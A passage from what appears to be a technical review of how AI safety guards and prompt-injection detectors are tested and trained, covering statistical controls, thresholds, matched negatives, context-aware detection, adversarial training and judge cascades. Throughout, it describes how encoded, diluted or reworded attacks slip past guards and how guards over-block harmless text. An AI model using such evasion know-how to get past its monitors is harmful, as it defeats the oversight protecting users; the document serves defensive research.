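| Unsafe text in neutral filler | 76% | 25% |
| Unsafe text repeated | 85% | 68% |

Recall fell by 51 points with filler but only 18 with repetition, so the harmful text's falling share of the input probably caused most of the drop. Without the second row, the whole 51 points would look like an effect of length. The 18 points may understate the effect of length, because repetition also gives the guard many more copies of the harmful text, which may offset some of the difficulty of a long input.

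Another test supports the same explanation. When Chen and colleagues let six guards attend only to the unsafe text, average recall rose from 48% to 70%. Recall fell to 24% when they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, so shortening the input alone did not help.

Some guards also stop giving usable verdicts on very long inputs. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted each one as an error. Testers should report these failures separately from wrong verdicts, because a system could block an input when the verdict is unreadable.

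### Controls and the mistakes they prevent

Every cell needs harmless text, or a guard that flags everything in a certain style will appear to recognise attacks. Besides the matched negative, the untouched host and the host with an ordinary sentence added are useful, simpler comparisons. Heimann and colleagues used a standard contract clause about sending notices as the added sentence. A guard that reacts to this clause is detecting that text was inserted, regardless of its content.

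The harmless versions must also cover every length. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that at its default threshold, DeFuse flagged all the harmless 2,000-word documents as well as all the attacks, so a test made up only of attacks would make it seem perfect at that length.

A difference in prompt length can also make a probe seem to detect harmful content. In Zhang and colleagues' study of encoded requests, the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Length alone would separate them with an AUROC of 0.65, and encoding preserves the difference. A probe that had learned only to measure length could therefore score above chance on text that the guard can't read.

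The usual safeguard is a permutation test. Researchers shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times, calculate the AUROC after each shuffle, and count the real result as significant if it beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones. But free shuffling also breaks the link between label and length, so a probe that measures length passes easily. A length-matched null test preserves this link by shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length, so the probe has to beat what length alone could achieve.

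The table shows how many of the 19 altered forms of text passed as each requirement was added:

| Requirement | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Beats freely shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Beats labels shuffled within length groups | 6 | 7 |
| Also clearly beats the probe's results on unreadable forms | 4 | 4 |
| Also does so on prompts the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |

The length-matched test reduced the number of forms that appeared measurable for Llama Guard 3 from 17 to 6. Most of the 11 it removed were probably false positives. The language model underlying Llama Guard 3 could not decode any prompts in 12 of the 19 forms, so at least 10 of the original 17 must have been unreadable to it. Only one of the remaining six was unreadable, so the test removed at least nine unreadable forms.

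That one was a simple letter-shifting cipher, which had produced the largest result in the researchers' first analysis. The probe suggested that Llama Guard 3 had recognised the harm in 77 of 100 requests but blocked none. Zhang and colleagues rejected the result because the probe did almost as well on other forms that the underlying model can't read. A length-matched test is therefore necessary but doesn't rule out every surface clue.

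Holding out prompts prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising individual prompts and reproducing their labels. Zhang and colleagues first tested their probe on encoded versions of the prompts they had fitted it to, which made this possible. On encoded versions of prompts left out of the fitting, the highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The first figure alone would have suggested that encoding barely affected the guard's representation of harm.

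Whole detectors need to be tested on held-out wording for the same reason. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) originally reported a perfect score for its detection method. A later test used 50 new business documents, 30 of which contained injections paraphrased to match the tone of the surrounding text. The full system caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 10% of the harmless documents. One component, which depends on an injection standing out from the text around it, caught none.

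The last control puts plain text inside the same wrapper, to check whether a guard is reacting to the sentence that announces the encoding. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests encoded with combining marks (accents and similar signs attached to letters), and the probe suggested that it had recognised another 56 as harmful but let them through. But it also blocked 44 of 100 harmless requests written in plain text inside the same wrapper. The 25 blocks were therefore not evidence that it had responded to harm, and the researchers withdrew the case.

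WildGuard blocked 45 of the same harmless requests without the wrapper, so the wrapper itself was not the cause. Only testing all the combinations could show this. When an attack comes with a fixed opening or layout, an experiment on style needs the same control, with the opening also placed in front of an ordinary sentence.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Biswas set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then kept that threshold for every other kind of input. Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from choosing a favorable one after seeing the attacks' scores. It also matches the situation of an operator who sets up a guard and then encounters new kinds of text.

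| Guard | Test set | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | Standalone injections | 55% | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmful instructions in documents | 65% | 40% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Standalone injections | 53% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Jailbreaks | 1% | 17% |
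| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Harmful instructions in documents | 22% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Harmless-sounding instructions in documents | 69% | 15% |

The last column is essential. Prompt Guard 2 missed only 22% of the harmful instructions in documents, but it also flagged 15% of harmless documents instead of the intended 1%. When Biswas reset the threshold to restore the 1% rate, the classifier missed 68%. Results at the frozen threshold show what an operator would experience, while AUROC and results at a reset threshold show whether the scores still separate harmful from harmless inputs. The factorial experiment should report all three for each cell.

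### How confident the misses are

A guard that scores an attack just below the threshold has failed less badly than one that scores it near zero, because an operator could send borderline cases for a second check. Biswas measures this with severity:

S = the mean of (1 − *p*) over missed attacks,

where *p* is the guard's score. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and five attacks score 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01. The guard misses the last three, so S = (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.83. If the three misses had scored 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, recall would still be 40%, but S would be 0.60.

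Across all the guards and test sets with enough misses to calculate it, S was between 0.99 and 1.00, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 8% to 97%. S varied so little partly because of how it is defined. A missed attack scores below the threshold *t*, so S can't be lower than 1 − *t*. Prompt Guard 2 86M's threshold was 0.004, so its S would be above 0.996 even if every miss were borderline. Biswas points out this limit and adds that the missed attacks' average scores were between a thirtieth and a half of the threshold, so they did not cluster just below it.

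Severity can also improve while a guard gets worse. If a change of wording lowers the second attack's score in the first example from 0.70 to 0.45, the guard misses four attacks instead of three. The new miss is mild, so S falls from 0.83 to 0.76. Comparing S between styles therefore makes sense only alongside recall and the threshold.

A flawed test can also produce a high severity. Biswas discarded an early version that scored instructions without any host document, and a later one that counted ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, as attacks. Both had given a severity of about 0.99, almost the same as the final version.

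Calibration error is a more common measure of whether scores can be trusted. If a guard is well calibrated, about 10% of the inputs it scores near 0.1 are attacks. The pooled version groups inputs by score, then averages the differences between each group's average score and its actual share of attacks, weighted by group size.

On 60 documents with harmful instructions and 778 without, Prompt Guard 2 86M had a pooled calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Harmless documents far outnumber attacks, so the low scores given to attacks have little effect on the pooled error. A guard that returned zero for every document would catch no attacks, yet its pooled error would be only 60/838, or 0.072.

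When every input is an attack, the error is one minus the average score. A guard that scored every document at 0.07 would be well calibrated if 7% of the documents contained attacks, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. The higher figure, 0.907, therefore shows that Prompt Guard 2 gave attacks low scores on average, which is what an operator needs to know, but it doesn't show that the scores were wrong as probabilities.

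### Checking that missed attacks work

A guard's misses matter less if the attacks would have failed anyway. Biswas ran the injections through two small Qwen models and measured how often they worked, subtracting how often the models did the same thing without an injection. By this measure, about 41% of the attacks worked on one model and 43% on the other. For ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 86M, 38% to 44% of the missed attacks worked, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught ones, so the guards were evidently not missing only weak attacks. The Qwen models had no other defences, so an operator would need to repeat the check on the model in use.

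Studies of style particularly need to check that reworded attacks still work, because rewording can weaken an attack as well as hide it. When Biswas had a language model reword injections as ordinary prose, the guards missed more of them, but the injections' success rate fell from 38% to between 15% and 20%. Counting every missed injection as a successful attack would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

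The method used to judge success can introduce its own style effect. An undated Failure First blog post describes a test of whether shortened adversarial prompts still worked on six models. The first version of the test searched the replies for phrases typical of step-by-step help and produced a 94% success rate. When a language model judged the same replies by their content, the rate was 0%. The keyword grader had detected only the helpful format of the replies, so it would also have counted harmless instructions, such as how to make tea, as a success.

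The post is a minor source, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. The zero success rate for shortened prompts also depended on what the testers asked the judge. When they later counted a reply as a success if the model had treated the prompt as legitimate, a few of the shortened prompts succeeded. Researchers should therefore define success before the test and have people check a sample of the verdicts in each style. With the marmalade instruction, a program can check the last word of the summary, so the style of the rest of the summary can't affect the result.

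The same test shows why compactness, the second sense of density, is hard to isolate. The model that shortened the prompts kept their topic but removed much of their persuasive framing, so any difference between the long and short versions could come from the lost framing instead of the shorter length. A test of compactness needs the same checks on purpose and style as a test of wording.

### How many attacks the test needs

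Small experiments can miss even large effects. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested four ways of framing an injection, 20 times each, on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Attacks that claimed authority succeeded 12 times (60%) and neutrally worded ones five times (25%). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054).

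The number of attacks needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two recalls. The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell 80% recall from 70%, *n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 attacks per condition.

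The 290 attacks must be independent. Writing ten paraphrases of each of 29 attacks also produces 290 texts, but they provide much less information than 290 independent attacks, because a guard that catches one paraphrase will probably catch the others. If each attack has *m* versions, and the guard's results on any two versions of the same attack have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of texts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 290 texts provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Karne allowed for this by resampling whole requests, with all their wordings, when calculating the margins of error.

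Correlation becomes an advantage when each attack appears in both styles being compared. Only attacks that the guard catches in one style and misses in the other contribute to the difference. If the guard catches 12% of attacks only when they are written as commands and 2% only when they are written as polite asides, the difference is again ten points. The sum in square brackets falls from 0.37 to 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10² = 0.13, so about 100 pairs are enough. If the guard's verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the sum would return to 0.37 and pairing would not reduce the sample size.

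Interactions need more data, because they compare one difference with another. Suppose a polite style lowers recall from 80% to 70% in short inputs and from 70% to 50% in long ones. The style effect is ten points larger in long inputs. If each of the four cells uses an independent set of attacks, detecting this interaction takes about 650 attacks per cell, or 2,600 in total, compared with 580 for the simple difference. Using the same attacks in all four cells would usually reduce the number.

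Comparing false-positive rates at a realistic threshold requires even larger samples. By the same formula, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 harmless inputs per condition. An experiment with 290 harmless inputs per condition could reveal that a guard flags a fifth of them, but it couldn't reliably detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

Estimates from 100 prompts per cell can still be very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the wrapper alone reduced each guard's ability to separate harmful from harmless requests. For Llama Guard 3, they estimated losses of 5 to 12 percentage points, each with a margin of error of about 13 points, so none was distinguishable from zero. Every cell used the same prompts, but the researchers had saved individual verdicts only for the encoded harmful requests, so they had to treat the cells as independent. Saving every verdict would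 have taken almost no extra effort and let them compare the cells prompt by prompt, which would probably have narrowed the margins.

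## Training classifiers to ignore wording and format

The matched negatives that reveal a shortcut in testing can also help remove it in training. Suppose a training set has 100 harmful requests in indirect wording and 100 harmless ones in direct wording. A guard could classify all 200 correctly by flagging every indirect request, without recognising harm. If the developers add a version of each request in the other wording, that rule classifies only half of the 400 correctly, so the guard has to learn something else.

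In general, a style stops predicting the label when it is equally common on both sides:

P(style | harmful) = P(style | harmless).

Adding more attacks doesn't achieve this balance, because the new attacks have their own styles. Karne concludes that any style that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut.

### Fine-tuning on three levels of explicitness

Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests from the explicitness study and tested it on the other 197, keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to the same 1% false positive rate. Gemma answered 105 of the test requests when they were worded indirectly, and Qwen3Guard caught 24% of these before fine-tuning.

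In the table, "harm words" refers to XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The last column is average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from other benchmarks.

| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with harm words flagged | Recall on other benchmarks |
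|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as found, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus harm-word variants and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

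The paper reports recalls of 0.98 and 0.89 from different training recipes. The guard reached 0.98 when only the harmful requests in its training data came in three wordings. It also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts in their original wording. Indirect wording appeared mainly in the harmful training requests, so the guard treated it as a sign of harm. It may also have learned to recognise the style of the model that rewrote the requests, since only the harmful ones were rewritten.

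The 0.89 comes from the second recipe, which included both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings. The same prompt produced the rewrites of both, so the classifier could not infer the label from indirectness or from the rewriting model's style. The false alarm rate on indirect harmless prompts fell to 1.1%, but recall also fell by nine points. This recipe better shows what the method can do.

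Retraining helped much less on unfamiliar attacks. If the original guard were allowed to flag 2% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, its recall on the other benchmarks would rise to 53%, almost matching the retrained guard's 55%. It would also flag only 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. But it would catch just 45% of the answered indirect requests, so the clear advantage of retraining is on rewrites like those in the training data.

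The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with larger side effects. Training on harmful variants alone raised recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding harmless variants cut those false alarms to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%, though the guard still flagged 30% of XSTest.

### Why hard negatives undid the gains

Developers often try to reduce false alarms with hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Adding these examples barely reduced the false alarms on harm words, and recall on the other benchmarks fell back to its original level. Recall on requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 4%.

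This did not show up in the results on held-out requests, where recall stayed at 91%. The harmful variants in the training data evidently preserved recall only on requests of that kind. When Karne added the same hard negatives to the training data for the guard trained on unmodified requests, its recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%.

OR-Bench requests are all labelled safe, but they tend to be indirect and touch on alarming subjects. Persuasive attacks are written in much the same way, so training on OR-Bench made the guard less likely to flag them. A matched negative avoids this problem because the training data also contains a harmful request in the same style.

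To reduce the false alarms on harm words, Karne took 450 harmless requests that contain such words and added them at all three levels of explicitness. This lowered the XSTest rate from 9.4% to 6.8%. A distillation term, which penalises the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless text, lowered it further to 4.8%. For a harmless example, the quantity that training minimises becomes

−log *s*(safe) + Σ *s*(*k*) · log(*s*(*k*) / *t*(*k*)),

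where *s*(*k*) is the probability the new guard gives to verdict *k* and *t*(*k*) is the original guard's. The sum is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they diverge. The cost was lower recall on persuasive requests, which fell from 36% to 23%.

The harmless requests containing harm words worked only when the training data also included ordinary harmless requests. When Karne used them as the only harmless examples, the guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary chat prompts scores near 1. The threshold had to be raised to 0.9995 to compensate, and recall on the other benchmarks fell to 18%.

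### Matched negatives for activation probes

Kale and Vishwanath applied the same principle to activation probes that relied on position and formatting as shortcuts. For each attack in the wrapper, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as harmless examples. They also added the attack without its wrapper as a harmful example, so that the wrapper would not predict either label. Finally, they added as harmless examples every moment of the clean runs, in which the agent did the same tasks without an injection. The table shows the median share of each kind of text flagged at the default threshold across six models.

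| Text in the tool output | Familiar applications, before | Familiar, after | New applications, before | New, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without the wrapper | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms fell sharply and the probes still caught nearly every unwrapped attack. Harmless instructions to people, which were in neither training set, also set off far fewer false alarms. At the default threshold, tool outputs sent for a second check fell from 315,000 to 74,000 per million.

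Part of the improvement came from the classifier, because Kale and Vishwanath replaced the conventional training procedure with a logistic regression that penalises large weights. On the original data, this change alone reduced the share of clean twins flagged from 80% to 59%, but the classifier still flagged 95% of look-alikes. The rest of the improvement came from the new data.

To find out which addition removed which shortcut, the researchers added each one separately and kept the classifier and the model layer fixed:

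| Added to the original data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unwrapped attacks flagged, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 87% |
| Clean moments from other points | 45% | 94% | 83% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 76% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 60% |
| Unwrapped attacks | 64% | 96% | 89% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 56% |
| Full recipe, with every moment of the clean runs | 17% | 11% | 58% |

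Training on harmless examples from the same positions in conversations as the adversarial ones mostly stopped the classifier from relying on position. Training on harmless examples with the same formatting as the adversarial ones stopped it from relying on formatting. An equal number of harmless examples from other positions helped much less than the position-matched ones, so the benefit came from matching the position and not just from adding harmless data.

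Look-alikes also caused most of the drop in detection in new applications. The retrained probes ranked unwrapped attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the conventional probes did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), but they gave lower scores overall, so a lower threshold would recover some of the missed attacks. However, when thresholds were reset on the new application's own traffic to flag 1% of normal outputs, the retrained probes caught 74% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the conventional probes caught 87%.

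The correction only partly carried over to other attack formats. All the look-alikes in training used one wrapper, so two other formats still appeared only in attacks. In familiar applications, the retrained probes still flagged 49% of harmless notices in those two formats. Kale and Vishwanath suggest adding look-alikes in every format.

The same data also helped a simple word-count classifier, whose flag rate on look-alikes in familiar applications fell from 81% to 4%. In all the results from familiar applications, the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise an account number or email address, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account within each application.

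### Measuring over-defence with NotInject

Over-defence is the tendency to flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for it called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and calculated

Δ*r*(*w*) = *R*(harmless) − *R*(attacks),

where *R* is the rank of word *w* and the most common word has rank 1. A word that ranks 40th in attacks and 2,000th in harmless prompts has a difference of 1,960, which makes it a candidate trigger word. After a language model and three people had removed unsuitable candidates, GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences around the rest. A third of the sentences contain one trigger word, a third contain two and a third contain three.

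| Guard, 2024 | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 28.3% |

A guard that never flags anything would score 100% on NotInject, so the score means little without the second column. Llama Guard 3 allowed nearly every sentence, but it is designed to detect harmful content and caught few of the injections. The guard introduced in *Safety Reconstructed* allowed all 339 sentences and is also a general safety classifier.

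InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own guard, which they later published as PIGuard. To reduce its over-defence, they trained it normally and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the guard flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the guard from scratch.

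| Training data | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| Plus attacks in 17 formats | 64.3% | 76.0% |
| Plus sentences with the flagged tokens | 87.3% | 77.4% |

The second row is consistent with Karne's conclusion. The researchers added attacks in formats such as email, JSON and HTML, but no harmless text in the same formats. The guard caught more attacks but raised more false alarms. The missing harmless examples may also help explain why PIGuard later flagged so many harmless tool outputs, although NotInject tests vocabulary and can't show that directly.

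The 87.3% score probably overstates how well the method generalises. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the corrective sentences and NotInject with the same prompt, so the guard trained on text very similar to the test data. A good NotInject score is also weak evidence of how the guard will handle other kinds of harmless text. Liu found, for example, that false alarms on ordinary prose don't predict false alarms on tool outputs.

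### Consistent verdicts across paraphrases

Matched examples need labels, but Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used unlabelled text to train guards to give every paraphrase of a text the same score. They worked with guards that judge a model's replies, not users' prompts, and did not test the method against deliberate attacks.

For each reply, a small language model writes paraphrases and removes any that it judges to have changed the meaning. The guard gives each remaining version a probability *p* of being safe. The researchers calculate one target score for the whole set and train the guard to reduce the average distance from it:

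loss = (1/*n*) · Σ |*p* − target|.

The choice of target matters because a guard can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it calls every reply safe. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, the guards drifted toward calling every reply safe and lost accuracy on a benchmark with human labels. Using the median as the target also lowered accuracy.

The method sets its target according to how the scores are distributed. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The average, 0.39, is above the median, 0.20, because the guard scores a few versions as much safer than the rest. The method therefore sets the target at the 25th percentile, 0.15. It uses the 75th percentile when a few versions score as much less safe than the rest, and the 40th when the scores are spread roughly evenly.

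With this target, benchmark accuracy rose by about one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and was almost unchanged for the sixth. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the average rate at which at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. This average gives equal weight to three groups: replies the guard first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Before training, the rates in those groups were 50%, 83% and 0.25%, so the average is a poor measure of how often verdicts change over all replies.

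Replies can also move between the groups. Pinneri and Louizos tried temperature scaling, which makes scores more or less extreme without moving any across 0.5. It can't change any verdicts, but it cut the rate of changed verdicts in one guard's ambiguous group from 50% to 3% by changing which replies were in the group. The accuracy gains are therefore better evidence that the training helped than a drop in one group's rate.

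The researchers also tested styles absent from training, including legal language and pirate talk. Verdicts became more consistent in 14 of 18 comparisons and less consistent in the other four. For the larger Granite guard, paraphrases changed the verdict on 27% of clearly safe replies after training, up from 19% before. Some of the changed verdicts may have been correct, because the model that checked whether paraphrases kept the original meaning was unreliable. In a standard test, only 64% of the pairs it accepted at the researchers' chosen similarity level had the same meaning, but a stricter confidence requirement raised this to about 92%.

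### Judging a sentence in context

Training a classifier on more styles doesn't give it information about what the user asked for. "Send the invoice to the address below" is useful to someone who asked how to bill a client but suspicious in a restaurant menu. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes a detector that uses both the user's request and the surrounding document.

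Context-Aware Detection (CAD) uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For each sentence, it first computes the embedding of the sentence alone. It then embeds the user's query together with the whole document, does so again with the sentence removed, and subtracts the second result from the first. If φ is the embedding, *q* the query, *d* the document and *s* the sentence, the classifier receives

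φ(*s*) joined to φ(*q*, *d*) − φ(*q*, *d* without *s*).

The first part represents what the sentence says, and the second represents what it adds to this query and document. Each part has 1,024 numbers. A small neural network turns all 2,048 numbers into a probability that the sentence is malicious. Before the agent reads the document, CAD deletes any sentence that scores above 0.5.

A language model generated the training documents, queries and attacks from examples in three AgentDojo applications. The researchers inserted the attacks at random points between sentences so that the classifier could not learn to detect them by position.

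They tested CAD on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, using the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks. AgentDyn has longer tasks and unfamiliar tools. Utility is the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
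| Prompt Guard 2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 36.7% | 48.4% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 4.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 47.4% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 3.5% |

CAD stopped about as many attacks as PIGuard and left the agent considerably more useful. Removing the query from CAD's input reduced utility on AgentDyn to 28.3%, and removing the surrounding document reduced it to 16.7%. Neither change made much difference on AgentDojo, perhaps because its tasks are simpler and closer to CAD's training data.

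CAD can only keep or delete whole sentences, so it can't remove an instruction from a sentence that also contains information the user needs.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Liu and colleagues then trained CAD on altered attacks to make it less sensitive to wording. They minimised

α · (loss on altered attacks) + (1 − α) · (loss on original data),

where the mixing parameter α sets how much weight the altered attacks get. At α = 0, CAD is unchanged.

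The attacks were altered in two ways. The first method slightly shifts each of the 2,048 numbers that represent an attack, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. This takes little compute, but the result may not correspond to any possible sentence. The second method uses a language model to paraphrase each attack in several styles, which produces real text that has not been optimised against the classifier.

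The table shows the results with paraphrases, against attackers who revise their wording after each failure:

| α | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
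| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The setting that stopped every attack on AgentDojo lowered utility there by 16 points and left the agent almost useless on AgentDyn. Shifting the embeddings gave a similar trade-off between security and utility at small values of α and a less severe one at larger values. At α = 0.05, utility was 44.0% and 2.1% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 7.0% and 2.9% on AgentDyn.

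Small differences on AgentDyn may be noise. CAD deletes fewer sentences at a higher detection threshold, so utility should stay the same or improve, but when the researchers raised the unmodified CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, utility fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The apparent harm from an α of 0.001 is smaller than that drop. The collapse at an α of 0.05 is too large to dismiss as noise.

The collapse may have occurred because the new styles appeared under only one label. Liu and colleagues paraphrased only the malicious sentences and shifted only the malicious embeddings. CAD could have learned to delete anything written in the new styles, much as Karne's guard learned to flag indirect requests when only the harmful ones came in three wordings. Paraphrasing the harmless sentences in the same styles would test this explanation.

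The best α also depends on the application. Adversarial training made the banking and Slack agents much safer with little or no loss of utility, but in the GitHub tasks it greatly reduced utility and improved security only modestly. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α on a validation set that reflects the tasks the agent will perform.

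## Judges, layered filters and limits on what an agent may do

Retraining can make a guard less sensitive to wording, but a guard that receives only a tool output must score "pay this bill" the same whether or not the user asked for the payment. A judge that also receives the user's request and a definition of an attack can check whether the instruction serves that request.

### What a judge gains from knowing the task

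Liu tried this with two small judges, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked it to classify whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The table shows the attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, with the best guard on the agent benchmarks for comparison.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
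|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Horizon Labs guard | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The two judges did respectably for models not trained for this task. Llama can't have memorised AgentDojo, because its training data ended six months before the benchmark came out. But a guard with 308 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of either judge, beat both.

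The BIPIA column suggests that a judge's detection rate depends heavily on the question it is given. Liu asked about actions, and the Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question, for instance by reversing the text. Liu tried only one prompt. A broader question might close some of this gap, but would probably cause more false alarms.

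Giving a classifier the user's task also doesn't reliably help if the classifier wasn't trained to use it. Sheltron has an input slot for the user's goal, though its documentation doesn't describe using it this way. When Liu filled the slot, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, its false-positive rate at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. CAD was trained with the user's query and did benefit from it.

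Biswas tested a judge that was not given the task. He asked Qwen2.5 7B whether an input contained a prompt injection, used the probability of "yes" as the score, and froze the threshold as he had for the guards. The judge missed 80% of the harmless-sounding instructions in documents. Its AUROC on them was 0.91, so it mostly ranked them correctly, but nearly all the scores were too low for the frozen threshold. It flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so an operator could have lowered the threshold to catch more of the instructions.

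### A cheap judge with an expensive one behind it

The judges in the contract study did not receive the lawyer's question either, only an excerpt and the two-part test of target and effect. Their good results therefore came from stronger models and a clear definition, not from information about the task.

Strong models are expensive to run on every page, so Heimann and colleagues also tested a cascade. Claude Haiku 4.5 screens every excerpt, and Claude Opus 4.8 checks only the ones that Haiku flags. If *c*₁ is the cost of screening a document, *c*₂ the cost of a full check and *f* the fraction of text that goes on to the second model, the cost per document is roughly

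*c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂.

Most contracts contain no attack, so *f* is small. The cascade cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, and Opus alone cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade. The cascade caught 90% of the planted attacks and raised no false alarms on unaltered contracts. Haiku alone flagged 80% of contracts over the harmless date request, while the cascade flagged none.

The researchers compared this with the simpler remedy of keeping only the flags that Haiku gave with at least 95% confidence. That saved another 0.02 cents per contract, but recall fell to 84.4% and the date request still triggered flags on 65% of contracts. Haiku evidently assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes, so a second check was more useful than a stricter threshold.

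The cascade can't catch anything that Haiku misses, because Opus never receives it. Opus can also overrule a correct flag. This didn't lose any of the planted instructions, but Haiku caught more of the false claims about settled questions than Opus did, so the cascade probably loses some of those. The saving would shrink if contracts routinely contained harmless notes to AI readers, because Haiku would send most of them on to Opus. Heimann and colleagues did not measure delay or performance on other kinds of document. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the exact prices and error rates will soon be out of date.

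### Jev, general judges and guards on the same attacks

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, with five LLM judges and two of Meta's guard models. Every system received the same 100 cases per condition, and the same policy turned their scores into decisions. The table shows the results for cases with no attempt to mislead the judge. A dash means the system was not tested.

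| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Injections caught | Phishing emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 97% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 95% | 64% |
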